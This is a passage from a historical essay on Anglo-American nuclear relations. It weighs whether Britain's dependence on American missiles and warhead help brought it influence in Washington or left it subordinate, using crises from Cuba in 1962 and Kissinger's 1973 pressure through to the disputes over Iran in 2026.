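Memoirs from President Kennedy's circle, above all Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, say that at dinner on 23 October Ormsby-Gore suggested pulling the quarantine line in from 800 miles to 500 to give Khrushchev longer to think, and that the President agreed at once. Catterall calls *Thirteen Days* misleading and says that Theodore Sorensen, the President's speechwriter, ghost-wrote it.

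The navy did patrol out to 500 nautical miles, the figure Colman (2018) gives. But according to the National Security Archive's *The "Eyeball to Eyeball" Myth* (2008), the ships carrying missiles had already turned for home by 24 October and were at least 500 nautical miles from the nearest American warship. So even if Ormsby-Gore changed the order, the change probably made little difference to those ships.

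The British role in publishing the photographs is better documented. Much of the British press, including the right-wing *Daily Telegraph*, doubted the American story. On the evening of 23 October, Philip de Zulueta, Macmillan's private secretary, prompted Cooper to release edited pictures of the missile sites in London. Bruce supported Cooper, and the Pentagon gave permission but then withdrew it. British television showed the pictures while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was still refusing to give them to American reporters. Bruce recorded in his diary an anxious call from the White House after midnight, asking which pictures had been released.

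Britain had a small but real influence here. The Americans released evidence sooner than Washington had intended because a British official, de Zulueta, asked for it. He succeeded because two Americans in London agreed with him, the sort of coalition Risse-Kappen describes. Britain's nuclear access played no visible part.

### The offer of the Thors

The nuclear relationship did give Macmillan one thing to bargain with. Britain still had sixty Thor missiles, which it had decided that summer to retire. On the evening of 26 October he asked Kennedy whether it would help Khrushchev save face if Britain immobilised them during a conference. According to the JFK Library's transcript, *President Kennedy's telephone call with British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan*, Kennedy promised to put the idea "into the machinery". But he was wary of "too many dismantlings", since the Soviets might ask about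 the American missiles in Turkey and Italy. Macmillan replied that Britain had sixty, more than enough to match those in Cuba.

The next day he sent Kennedy a draft message to Khrushchev. It proposed that the Soviets stop work on the sites, import no more missiles and make the existing ones inoperable, all under United Nations supervision. The Americans would lift the quarantine and leave Cuba alone. Britain would immobilise the Thors for as long as this standstill lasted. British experts had planned for crews to take the missiles off their launch ramps and store them under cover, so that inspectors would need to look only at the ramps.

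Ormsby-Gore reported that Kennedy was "not happy" with the plan. McGeorge Bundy told de Zulueta overnight that it was "not yet right", though it might be useful if the crisis got worse. Sir Patrick Dean, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, had permission to mention the Thors to U Thant, the acting secretary-general, if doing so would be decisive, but he did not. On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles. Bundy guessed years later that Kennedy had wanted no British action until he asked for it, while McNamara thought the president had simply been refusing politely.

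Neither Macmillan's offer nor Britain's nuclear forces gave him a say in how the Cuban missile crisis ended. The offer was less generous than it sounds, because the Thor missiles were already due to be withdrawn. They were also the most usable missiles in the crisis, with 59 of the 60 ready to fire within fifteen minutes. Britain had its own bombers too, and Scott reckons in *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that it could attack the Soviet Union with a force comparable to the one the Soviets could use against the United States.

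Macmillan's officials were worried about how Britain would look. On the Saturday morning Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, considered what would happen if Kennedy telephoned to announce an attack and Macmillan asked for more time. Caccia wrote that Kennedy would already have decided and would think Britain had "wanted to chicken out" at the decisive moment. He expected the request to change nothing and to damage relations with Washington for a long time.

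This comes close to anticipatory compliance, since nobody in Washington had threatened anything. But Caccia's brief, as Twigge and Scott quote it, does not mention Skybolt or warheads. He mainly objected that a late appeal would fail, and he wanted Britain to act sooner by having Dean raise the Thors with U Thant. Fear of American displeasure affected the timing and tone of British diplomacy more than its aims.

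### Consultation, reassurance or influence

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy twice promised Macmillan that they would talk before he went further. The JFK Library's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation Between President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan* (1962) summarises the first call, in which he said that he would not invade until they had spoken again. On 26 October he said he would telephone before doing anything "of a drastic nature". Caccia told ministers that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". The British chiefs of staff also expected to be informed at the last moment rather than asked for advice.

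It is also unclear what Macmillan would have advised. On the telephone he repeatedly raised the danger to Berlin. But on 23 October he spoke privately with General Lauris Norstad, NATO's American commander, who reported the conversation to Kennedy. According to *Telegram from General Norstad to McGeorge Bundy, October 24*, Macmillan "quite definitely accepted" that the United States might take Cuba by force. With the mistakes of Suez in mind, he thought prompt success would overcome European objections. Norstad stressed that this was a personal view. Still, Kennedy had heard both caution and consent from Macmillan, so it is difficult to argue that Macmillan held him back from an invasion.

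Catterall bases his case for British influence on events at the United Nations. U Thant's first appeal, on 24 October, asked for a pause in shipments and in the quarantine but made no provision for checking the missiles. Dean pressed him to insist on inspection and suggested that he fly to Cuba, which apparently had not occurred to him. Catterall credits Dean with helping to prevent a wider war. That seems to overstate Dean's role, because U Thant reached Havana at the end of the month, after Khrushchev had backed down, and Castro refused inspection, so American ships checked the missiles at sea as they left. Dean clearly influenced U Thant, but his effect on American policy is less clear. The American reply to U Thant on 27 October resembled a proposal that Macmillan had sent that day, but Catterall cannot establish whether Rusk had seen it when he presented his draft of the reply.

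The British did not know about the most important concession, Kennedy's secret assurance to Khrushchev that he would remove the American missiles from Turkey. Ormsby-Gore knew that Kennedy thought the missiles nearly worthless and saw some merit in a trade, which was more than most allies knew. But Macmillan's government opposed a trade, and the Americans hid the deal from it. On 28 October de Zulueta was still asking Bundy which missiles in Turkey were operational and who manned them.

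On 19 November, the day before the quarantine ended, Sir Kenneth Strong, head of the Joint Intelligence Bureau, reported that the Americans had been ready to go to war without consulting Britain. Macmillan thought the report important enough to send to the Queen, according to Gulf News' *UK kept in the dark about Cuba crisis*.

Historians disagree more about how to characterize Britain's role than about what happened. Rawnsley (1995), in *How Special is Special?*, concludes that Britain's role was limited to consultation and that it did not actively help to resolve the crisis, though it would not passively support American decisions it disliked. Twigge and Scott find that the Thors had almost no political significance. Bundy's answer about the Thors fits well with Ashton's view that Washington understood interdependence as central control. The Spectator's *How the British helped JFK navigate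 the Cuban Missile Crisis* gives Britain more credit, stressing that Kennedy called in Ormsby-Gore to go through his options before telling the American public.

Kennedy asked for British views during the Cuban missile crisis and seems to have valued them. But no one has shown that Macmillan's advice changed a decision about the blockade, an invasion or the terms of the settlement. Even the word "consultation" slightly overstates Britain's role in the opening days, when Kennedy told the British what he had decided. The telephone calls were closer to mutual reassurance. Kennedy got a friendly listener who could help with European opinion, and Macmillan could tell Parliament that he was in touch with the president.

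### Grenada, 1983

Grenada, a Caribbean island and former British colony, had the Queen as its head of state. In October 1983 a faction of its Marxist government murdered the prime minister, Maurice Bishop, and neighbouring states asked the United States to intervene. Margaret Thatcher wanted Reagan to stay out.

Thatcher had very little time to object to the American invasion of Grenada. On 24 October 1983 ministers were still assuring Parliament that they had no sign of an invasion. *Grenada* (released 2013) shows that Reagan wrote to her at 18:47 that evening that he was giving "serious consideration" to a request to intervene, and again at 22:00 that he had decided to "respond positively". Thatcher replied at 00:30 that the decision caused "the gravest concern". At 06:56 Reagan answered that he saw an invasion as "the lesser of two risks".

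Reagan telephoned Thatcher on 26 October to apologise. In the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Grenada* (1983), a record of the call, he blames the secrecy on fear of a leak in Washington and says that by the time he received her concerns "the zero hour had passed". He also says the troops landed at about 5:30 a.m. Washington time, or 9:30 a.m. in London. Thatcher had therefore sent her protest nine hours before the landing, and Reagan had replied about two and a half hours before it. The force may have been on its way by then, but he could still have recalled it. He also told her the invasion had been planned in a matter of hours, but The New York Times (2013) reported when the files opened that British officials had later concluded the Americans planned it long in advance.

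Britain had no influence over the American decision to invade Grenada in October 1983, even though the nuclear relationship was in excellent order. Reagan had agreed to supply the Trident D5 the year before, and American cruise missiles were due at Greenham Common within weeks. Washington badly wanted those missiles deployed on time, which should have helped Thatcher. But she wanted them too, for her own reasons, so a threat to delay them would not have been believable, and she hardly had time to make one.

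The episode is also poor evidence that Britain was subordinate. Thatcher objected in writing and sent no troops, and Britain still got its missiles. Once the operation had begun, an apology was probably the most her friendship with the president could obtain.

### Reykjavik and Camp David, 1986

Thatcher had much more influence on Reagan three years later. At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed eliminating ballistic missiles within ten years, and even all nuclear weapons. If the Americans had given up ballistic missiles, they would have had no Trident to sell to Britain or service. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence project, to the laboratory.

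American officials briefed the NATO allies shortly before the meeting, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, briefed them the day after, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1986). The officials could hardly have warned the allies about Reagan's offer, because he largely improvised it.

Thatcher went to Camp David on 15 November, almost five weeks later. Her private secretary, Charles Powell, had prepared a speaking note and a draft of "the sort of press statement which we would like to see emerge" (Powell, *Camp David*, 1986). According to the note, she was to begin by telling Reagan that he was absolutely right not to bargain away SDI. She was also to accept an agreement on intermediate-range missiles on the basis discussed at Reykjavik, although Britain would still have preferred to keep some American missiles in Europe. She would therefore support the project Reagan cared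 about most and concede a lesser point before asking for anything.

In return Thatcher got a joint statement that set more modest priorities, including an agreement on intermediate-range missiles and a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons over five years, and did not mention eliminating ballistic missiles. Sir Geoffrey Howe, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that the two leaders had agreed that NATO would continue to need "effective nuclear deterrence based on a mix of systems" (Hansard, 1986). Reagan also confirmed his full support for supplying Trident.

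The Times thought this omission showed that the two sides had not settled their main disagreement. It was right about Reagan's beliefs, which Thatcher did not change, and *From Reykjavik to Fulton* traces the difference between them into the lectures they gave after leaving office. But the omission suited her, because a goal missing from the agreed priorities was less likely to become policy. The priorities also lasted. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed them in June 1987, and Reagan reaffirmed them with Thatcher the next month.

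Britain's nuclear status may partly explain Thatcher's success. It gave her a strong motive and a natural reason to ask for the meeting. It probably also made her request about Trident easy to grant, since Reagan had already promised the missile. But France, which bought no American missiles, also opposed the elimination plan, so an ally did not need privileged access to object.

Thatcher's standing with Reagan got her several hours with him at the right moment in 1986. That standing cannot fully explain the outcome, because she had it in 1983 too and received only an apology. One difference was that in 1986 many officials in Washington agreed with her. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Reagan in late October that eliminating ballistic missiles would be very risky. Thatcher also met Shultz and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, on her trip.

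The Soviets were still tying everything to SDI and Reagan's own military was uneasy, so he would probably have let the idea fade anyway. Thatcher added a public text, partly along British lines, that American sceptics could cite. That counts as influence, and here the nuclear tie helps to explain it. As at Nassau, though, much of what Britain won was the security of its own supply.

### The pattern, and how far to trust it

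British advice did not reverse an American decision about using force in any of these crises. It had more effect when there was time and when American officials were divided, as after Reykjavik. Over Cuba and Grenada, the president had decided before he told London. A small group in Washington made the most sensitive choices, and sharing warhead designs did not bring British officials into that group.

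Engelsberg Ideas' *The Special Relationship in a world of hard power* argues that British leverage depended more on what Britain might withhold than on what it could offer. This fits the cases where Britain failed to influence Washington fairly well. Kennedy did not need British ships for his blockade, and Reagan did not need British troops in Grenada. Macmillan offered the Thors, but Kennedy could decline them without losing anything.

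The evidence on autonomy is more favorable to Britain. Macmillan went to Moscow and refused to join the embargo on Cuba, and Thatcher condemned the American invasion of Grenada. No American official appears to have threatened the nuclear supply in any of these cases. Suez was the only crisis in which Washington forced a British government to abandon its policy, and it did so through financial pressure.

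Five crises are a small sample, and historians did not choose them at random. They know the Cuban missile crisis almost hour by hour because Kennedy taped his meetings and Macmillan's staff kept records of his calls. If a British official talked an American colleague out of a bad idea before it became a crisis, there may be no record of it. Including the Korean War, Vietnam or the October 1973 war would also add sharper disagreements.

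The sample also favours periods of good relations. Hopkins and Young, in *The Anglo American Special Relationship*, say the relationship revived in the Macmillan years after Suez and again under Reagan and Thatcher, and the other four crises all fall within those periods. Britain had little influence over American decisions even then, so it probably did not have much more when relations were worse. The finding that Britain could safely defy Washington is less certain, because Kennedy and Reagan may have tolerated defiance that a president less friendly to Britain would have punished.

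## American use of nuclear help to press Britain

Kennedy and Reagan tolerated much British dissent without restricting nuclear help. Other administrations did restrict it, or threatened to, and those episodes are the closest historians have to an experiment on dependence. Often, though, Washington restricted help for reasons unrelated to British behaviour. Such decisions show how exposed Britain was, but not whether ministers would give up a policy to keep the help, because nobody had asked them to.

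### Decisions taken for American reasons

Congress passed the McMahon Act in 1946 to establish civilian control of atomic energy and American control of atomic secrets, not to get anything from Britain. In March of that year, British police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist on the wartime project who had given secrets to the Soviet Union, and this weakened Britain's case for an exemption.

The cut-off did not make British ministers more obedient. In October 1946 a small group of them considered building a plant to enrich uranium. Hugh Dalton and Sir Stafford Cripps, who ran economic policy, thought the country could not afford it. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and persuaded the meeting to support it. He did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked to the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him. According to an official who was there,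 he wanted a British bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain would probably have built a bomb even without the cut-off, since ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, before the act passed. But once the Americans had stopped nearly all their nuclear help, Britain had little left to lose by going ahead.

Britain's own bomb also helped it regain American nuclear assistance. When Congress relaxed the law in 1958, it allowed the transfer of sensitive warhead design information only to allies that had already made "substantial progress" with their own weapons, a condition that Britain alone met.

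Skybolt is a more complicated case. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted to cancel the missile in 1962 because it was expensive and kept failing its tests, and he was not demanding anything from London. Kennedy later asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, to find out how the decision had turned into a crisis. Neustadt's report, finished in November 1963, blamed confusion more than ill will. McNamara had warned Peter Thorneycroft, the British defence minister, early in November 1962. He then waited for the British to ask for Polaris as a replacement, while Thorneycroft waited for the Americans to offer it.

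By December some American officials saw an opportunity in the muddle. Doyle (2015), in *A Foregone Conclusion?*, describes how the offer shrank over two days. On 9 December McNamara mentioned Polaris to Sir Solly Zuckerman, the British defence ministry's chief scientist, as one of four alternatives. On 11 December he gave Thorneycroft only three:

- Britain could finish developing Skybolt itself.
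- It could take Hound Dog, an existing air-launched missile that fitted British bombers badly.
- It could join a seaborne NATO force with multinational crews and ownership.

British officials feared that the State Department, which disliked independent nuclear forces, had won the argument in Washington. If the United States had not improved its offer, an American decision about a faulty missile would have ended Britain's independent nuclear force.

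Macmillan deserves only part of the credit for Britain getting Polaris. On 16 December, three days before the Nassau talks, Kennedy overruled the State Department and decided to offer the missile. He felt some obligation to replace Skybolt after cancelling it. In return, Britain would have to commit the missiles to a multilateral or multinational NATO force and strengthen its conventional forces. At Nassau, Kennedy first proposed to go on developing Skybolt for Britain alone and split the cost. Macmillan refused to pay half the cost of a missile that the Americans had just disparaged in public. His threat to walk out then helped to loosen the NATO condition, but he would probably have got Polaris without it.

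American officials could also reduce their help simply because Britain had less to offer. In June 1967 Harold Wilson announced that Britain would not buy Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. Fitting it to the British submarines would have cost about $400 million, roughly as much as the whole Polaris programme. Wilson was also trying to take Britain into the European Economic Community and wanted to persuade de Gaulle that it was becoming less dependent on Washington. The United States then almost stopped sharing its research. Peter Jones, who later designed the warhead for Chevaline, Britain's own upgrade of Polaris, recalled the Nixon administration's view that collaboration was a two-way street and that if Britain was not going beyond Polaris, "the street was closed". Collaboration resumed in the early 1970s, when Britain began work on Chevaline.

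This was a condition of a kind, but it concerned only British investment in nuclear weapons. Carter's hesitation over Trident's separately aimed warheads in 1979 also came without threats, though it worried the British government more than a delay alone would have. *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order* records that a British study had found redesigning the missile to do without them would at least double its cost. The closure of the Nevada test site to Britain in the 1990s was similar. In each case the Americans were concerned with something other than pressing Britain, but Britain had to adjust.

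### What Kissinger suspended in 1973

The clearest attempt at coercion came in the summer of 1973. Britain had joined the European Economic Community that January under Edward Heath. In April Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, announced a "Year of Europe", which was to end with the United States and the Community signing a declaration of principles. He wanted the declaration to link defence, trade and monetary policy. British officials suspected that he meant to use American protection of Europe to extract economic concessions.

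Kissinger also wanted to draft the declaration privately with the British, and Sir Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, had led him to think that this was agreed. Robb's *A strained partnership?* (2014) shows that Heath had never liked the idea. In July, after the French had objected, Heath told Nixon that Britain would pass on anything it discussed with the Americans to the other Community members, but would not tell the Americans what the members said among themselves.

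Kissinger therefore wanted the private channel back. On 30 July he warned Trend that if old friends behaved like this, the United States would treat them as it treated Luxembourg. Trend handed over the British records of the Community talks, on what he called a one-time basis. Kissinger was not satisfied, and on 9 August he told Nixon that he was cutting the British off from special intelligence. He preferred to hide where the order came from. In the State Department's published transcript, he explains that he is presenting it as a general review of liaison and adds, "I'm having the Agency heads do it."

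The same day, Kissinger discussed nuclear help with James Schlesinger, the new defence secretary. They agreed that Schlesinger would put off a meeting with British officials about upgrading Polaris, and Schlesinger's excuse was that he had not had time to read his briefing papers. They also discussed nuclear cooperation with France. A note to the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President's Assistant* quotes Kissinger saying that if the British knew Washington had another option, "they might buck up". Britain's access was valuable partly because nobody else had it, so Kissinger could threaten that value by helping France, without taking anything from Britain.

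| When | What Washington withheld | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August 1973 | Some of the special intelligence it passed to Britain | Unclear; presumably restored by late October, when Kissinger ordered another suspension |
| August 1973 | A meeting on upgrading Polaris, and an answer on whether Britain could buy Poseidon | At least until 28 August; in January 1974 Nixon approved more help with Polaris |
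| August 1973 | Treasury information about international monetary talks | Unclear |
| Late October 1973 | Intelligence, after disputes over the Middle East war | Temporary, but the dates are unclear |
| November 1973 | Intelligence again | Meant as a short punishment |

Robb says that the sources do not show which areas of intelligence sharing the Americans shut down in August, though British papers confirm that they shut down something. Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* says that the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, largely ignored Kissinger's order. That is plausible because both agencies used what the British collected, but it is harder to reconcile with the alarm in London, where the Joint Intelligence Committee met four times in August and September to discuss the American action. Perhaps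 the agencies withheld enough for the British to notice and kept sharing the rest.

The nuclear suspension was more limited than the word "suspension" suggests. Robb writes that the United States suspended nuclear cooperation, but his evidence is that Schlesinger postponed a meeting and would not answer a question. Robb says elsewhere that nuclear cooperation continued throughout the year. Nobody has shown that the Americans stopped supporting the missiles Britain already had. Still, a paper given to Heath in 1970 had called the British deterrent "entirely dependent" on American information and material. Heath had to decide soon how to upgrade it, so a few weeks' silence was enough to worry officials who needed an answer.

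Heath gave way on the procedure. In early September he wrote to Nixon promising close bilateral contact, and dropped his plan to give the Community full records of talks with the Americans. On 7 September Richard Sykes, a British diplomat, briefed one of Kissinger's aides on Britain's plans for a forthcoming Community meeting. British officials were now briefing the Americans on Community business, the reverse of what Heath had announced in July.

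Heath did not give way on the substance. The draft that the Community delivered on 19 September kept economic, political and security questions apart, as the British had wanted all along. He had also favoured some sort of declaration before the cut-off and had argued for one with the French. The pressure changed a British policy, but a fairly minor one. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the nuclear tie, because Kissinger applied all his measures within a few days. Trend had surrendered the records on 30 July, before Kissinger suspended anything.

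War in the Middle East soon showed how far this obedience went. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Heath wanted to stay neutral, and over the next few weeks he disappointed Washington repeatedly:

- He would not approve American reconnaissance flights over the war zone from British bases in Cyprus.
- He declined to put forward the ceasefire resolution that Kissinger wanted at the United Nations.
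- His government made it plain that the Americans should not ask to use British airfields to resupply Israel.

These matters were more important than the drafting of a declaration, and the Americans had shown only two months earlier what they might do. Heath refused because Britain got more than 60 per cent of its petroleum from Arab states. He feared an oil embargo more than he feared Kissinger, so in terms of the earlier model, complying now threatened more harm than refusing. The University of Warwick's *Transcript of Nixon phone call reveals depth of collapse* (2011), which summarises work by the historian Richard Aldrich, instead presents the restrictions on spy flights as Heath's retaliation for the American actions in August. Resentment may have contributed, but the discussions that Robb describes are mostly about oil and neutrality. The quarrel over the flights lasted until the summer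 of 1974.

In mid-October 1973 Kissinger considered using nuclear cooperation against the British, but decided to use intelligence instead. That autumn he commissioned a paper on ways of punishing Britain, which advised against anything lasting because it would damage American interests too. After reading it, he chose a short punishment, the November suspension. By January 1974 he was recommending more help for Polaris.

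At an energy conference in Washington the next month, Britain broke with France and backed Kissinger's plan for oil-consuming countries to act together. Kissinger had prepared for the meeting by threatening to outbid everyone for oil and by hinting that American troops might leave Europe. He thought threats over nuclear and intelligence cooperation unnecessary. Heath had his own reasons to want a joint policy, since he faced a miners' strike and oil prices were ruining his budget.

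Robb's book calls the coercion of 1973 rather successful. *Kissinger and the Diplomacy of Coercive Linkage in the "Special Relationship"* (Hughes and Robb, 2013) covers the whole period from 1969 to 1977 and finds that such linkage had mixed results and did not achieve what Kissinger sought. The second verdict seems more accurate even for 1973, because Kissinger got his private channel but never the declaration he had wanted it for.

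### Threats over the defence budget, 1974–76

Wilson returned to office in March 1974 with the economy in serious trouble and his party wanting large defence cuts. The Americans wanted him to keep British forces as they were. In particular, they asked him to continue the Polaris upgrade, keep the bases in Cyprus and honour Britain's commitments at Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean.

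At first the Americans relied on persuasion. Kissinger warned James Callaghan, then foreign secretary, that leaving Cyprus would weaken the Western position in the Mediterranean. He told the new cabinet secretary, Sir John Hunt, much the same thing with a series of expletives. The British government's defence review, announced in December, reduced the bases in Cyprus but, under American pressure, kept the intelligence posts there. Those posts had become more important to Washington because Turkey was about to shut American listening stations on its own soil in a quarrel with Congress.

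Some of Kissinger's colleagues were ready to give up on Britain as an ally, but the Americans did not cut their nuclear or intelligence help in response to the review. The American embassy in London thought that cutting it would have a "'cut off your nose to spite your face' quality". The embassy was describing the harm a supplier does to itself by withdrawing help, which in the model is the main limit on a threat to withdraw it.

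In 1975, with more cuts coming, Schlesinger made the threat explicit and openly used nuclear supply as leverage. He told Roy Mason, the British defence secretary, that further reductions would force Washington to reconsider its arrangements for exchanging intelligence and assisting with nuclear weapons, specifically including the Polaris force and the improvement of its missiles. Mason reported the threat to the prime minister. Kissinger conveyed a gentler version to Callaghan.

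Wilson replied that Mason should have told Schlesinger "to get stuffed". He doubted that President Ford or Kissinger would have supported such pressure. Callaghan thought they might, and Robb finds that both had approved Schlesinger's warning. More importantly, though, Wilson correctly guessed that the Americans did not intend to end the cooperation for good. He had disregarded American demands over British forces in the 1960s and come to little harm, and his government now cut the defence budget again.

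In November 1975 Wilson's ministers agreed to cut public spending by £3,750 million. Denis Healey, the chancellor, then sought an extra £550 million in defence cuts. Mason answered that this would do terminal damage to relations with the United States, and Hunt supported him. Wilson turned Healey down, and defence eventually contributed £193 million. Robb considers Kissinger's last warning, sent during this debate, largely irrelevant to the outcome, because Wilson already distrusted the Treasury's economics and wanted to protect projects such as the Polaris upgrade.

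But he wanted to protect that upgrade because he thought it gave him influence in Washington. Mason's argument about the Americans also seems to have carried weight with him. The threat did not stop the cuts, but concern for the relationship probably made them smaller. The government showed some anticipatory compliance, even though its leader dismissed the actual threat with contempt.

Schlesinger and Kissinger never carried it out. But Robb argues that the defence cuts lowered Britain's standing in Washington, and that this hurt Callaghan in 1976, when he needed American support for a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

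### Paying for missiles with bases and ships

Threatening to cut off an existing supply had brought the Americans little. They gained more by bargaining over a sale, and were doing so well before they sold Britain Trident. In the mid-1960s they wanted a base in the Indian Ocean, and Britain separated the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, from its colony of Mauritius. Washington helped to pay for this by secretly waiving up to $14 million of the research charge on Polaris, which both governments found a convenient way to hide the payment from Congress. Nobody had threatened to withhold the missiles. Britain later removed the islanders to make way for the base.

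Doyle thinks the sale of Trident brought the United States only modest benefits, and describes it as part of a transactional defence relationship. Under the 1980 terms for the Trident C4 missile, Britain paid a levy towards research and development. It also agreed to man the Rapier missiles that would defend American air bases in Britain, and said it would use the money it saved by buying American to improve its conventional forces.

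When Britain asked for the larger D5, the Reagan administration was worried specifically about the heavy cuts to the surface fleet in a 1981 review by John Nott, Thatcher's defence secretary. In the talks that began in February 1982, the Americans pressed Britain to keep the aircraft carrier *Invincible*, which it was about to sell to Australia. They thought the ship might be needed to deter Guatemala from attacking Belize, a former British colony. The British offered instead to keep two amphibious assault ships, *Fearless* and *Intrepid*. The Americans accepted and reduced the research charge to a fixed $116 million.

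The nuclear tie explains the change in British defence policy better here than in most other episodes. The Americans specified a ship, the British offered two cheaper ones instead, and the price of the missiles changed. Britain was also in a weak position. Thatcher could hardly refuse a deal, because the C4 would have become expensive to maintain once the American navy had given it up.

But ministers did not give up much. Keeping two old ships cost money that Nott had hoped to save, but the discount offset some of it. The American condition also left Britain better able to act alone, although no one in Washington had planned that. In April Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and *Fearless* and *Intrepid* carried part of the force that recaptured them.

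A sale gave the Americans two advantages that they had lacked in 1975, when Schlesinger could only threaten to damage an arrangement that his own government valued. They could ask for something specific, and they could let the price rise if they did not get it, with little harm to themselves. This fits the prediction that pressure should work best when Britain is about to buy. Doyle's evidence also supports a narrower conclusion than subservience. The Americans obtained air defence crews and two ships from a buyer with few alternatives, but they do not seem to have asked for a change in British foreign policy, which a seller with complete control might have done.

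### Lobbying for the W93

By 2020 Britain needed help from Congress as well as from the president. The Trump administration had asked for money to start work on the W93, a new warhead for American submarines. Britain planned to replace its own warhead with one that used the same aeroshell, the casing that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. If Congress refused to fund the American programme, the British one would take longer and cost more.

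Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, wrote to members of the congressional defence committees that April, urging them to fund the W93. This was an unusual step for a foreign defence minister, and when the letter became public in August it embarrassed a government that called its deterrent independent. House appropriators had removed the money, but in December Congress restored the $53 million the administration had requested.

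The programme was funded, as Britain wanted, but the White House, the Pentagon and the Republican majority in the Senate wanted the same thing, so Wallace probably made little difference. He could argue better than an American official that cancelling the warhead would hurt an ally. If that persuaded anyone, it was the familiar kind of British influence, used to secure Britain's own supply.

The letter also shows how dependence could constrain Britain without any American pressure. American arms controllers were arguing that the W93 was unnecessary. A British government with its own aeroshell could have stayed out of that debate or even agreed with them, but Wallace's government had a direct interest in the W93's supporters winning. Wallace would probably have held the same opinion anyway, since British ministers of both main parties firmly supported nuclear weapons.

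### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term was a harder test, because he was more willing than his predecessors to threaten allies in public. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on the boats were illegal. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, denied the report, and the British government would not discuss it.

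Britain and the United States disagreed publicly over Iran. In February 2026 Keir Starmer's government refused to let the Americans use Diego Garcia or RAF Fairford, in Gloucestershire, for an attack on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked at the end of the month without British help. On 1 March, after Iran had fired missiles at countries across the Gulf, Starmer agreed to let the Americans use British bases to strike Iranian missile sites, which he called a specific and limited defensive purpose. Trump complained that Starmer had taken too long.

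Starmer partly reversed his position when Iranian missiles were already endangering British citizens and friendly governments, so the nuclear tie is not the obvious explanation, even though the reversal looks like compliance. He still refused to join the original attack, and his position resembled the old formula that the use of British bases would be a joint decision.

Trump had other ways to show his displeasure. In January he had threatened Britain and several other European countries with tariffs for opposing his wish to acquire Greenland, then withdrawn the threat. He also attacked Starmer's agreement to hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius while keeping the base. No interruption of missile or warhead work became public during these quarrels. That is somewhat reassuring, but Kissinger's measures of 1973 were also secret at the time, and he had taken care to make them look like routine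 decisions by other people.

The disputes intensified an older argument about Britain's reliance on the United States. Defenders of the arrangement point to what the Americans gain from it. Britain helped to pay for the design of the missile compartment that both countries' next submarines will use, and it contributes scientists who can check American work on warheads. A president who ended the exchange would lose some of these benefits and disrupt his own navy's plans. Critics answer that Britain will need American missiles until the middle of the century, which gives every president elected before then leverage over it.

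Both descriptions are accurate, but neither is enough to predict how a British government will behave. The United States benefits from the nuclear relationship, which makes a complete cut-off unlikely, as it did in 1975. Those benefits are less likely to stop Washington from postponing a meeting or raising a price, which would do it very little harm and has been more effective at changing British policy. In June 2025 Starmer's government increased Britain's reliance in another way by announcing that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. The bombs would remain in American custody, so Britain could use them only if an American president agreed.

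## Britain compared with allies that had less nuclear access

Two weeks after his decision of 1 March, Starmer made a further concession over Iran by letting the Americans use British bases against Iranian sites to protect ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Middle East Eye's *UK must have independent nuclear deterrent says major parliamentary report*. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament attributes such concessions to Britain's nuclear dependence. In its briefing *We need an independent defence policy* (2026), it argues that this dependence has subordinated Britain to Trump, so that the prime minister "fails to stand up to the US when needed".

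Comparing Britain with allies that had no American missiles to lose is one way to test both claims. Britain should have followed Washington more often than those allies did if the supply made it obedient, and got more from Washington if the supply brought influence. Australia, Canada, West Germany and France are the obvious candidates, though none matches Britain closely.

### Vietnam

Sir Robert Scott, a senior official under Macmillan, recorded that the decision to take Polaris had "put us in America's pocket for a decade" (quoted by Plesch). Two years after Nassau, President Lyndon Johnson asked Harold Wilson to send British soldiers to Vietnam. Johnson cared more about a visible British presence than about military strength, and by Wilson's account a platoon of bagpipers would have been enough. Wilson refused throughout Johnson's presidency. When Johnson asked, Britain had signed for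 its missiles but not yet received them, and its first Polaris submarine did not go on patrol until 1968.

Wilson had several reasons for not sending troops to Vietnam. He had a tiny majority, and his party's left wing hated the war. Tens of thousands of British troops were already defending Malaysia against Indonesia. Britain had also co-chaired the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina with the Soviet Union, which gave him an excuse to present himself as a mediator.

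Some American officials considered putting pressure on Harold Wilson over Vietnam, but they thought of using support for the pound rather than nuclear access. In July 1965 McGeorge Bundy wrote to Johnson that a British brigade in Vietnam would be worth a billion dollars when sterling was next in trouble. Johnson did not insist on that bargain. The Americans helped to support sterling that September, and in return they wanted Britain not to devalue and to keep its forces east of Suez.

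Wilson seems to have seen his dependence in the same terms. When Frank Cousins, a trade union leader in his Cabinet, pressed him to denounce the Vietnam War, he is said to have answered that "we can't kick our creditors in the balls". He supported American aims in public but sent no troops, and in June 1966 he dissociated Britain from the bombing of oil depots near Hanoi and Haiphong. Britain still got Polaris on time. The Americans cut back the exchange of research after 1967, but they said this was because Britain had decided against Poseidon.

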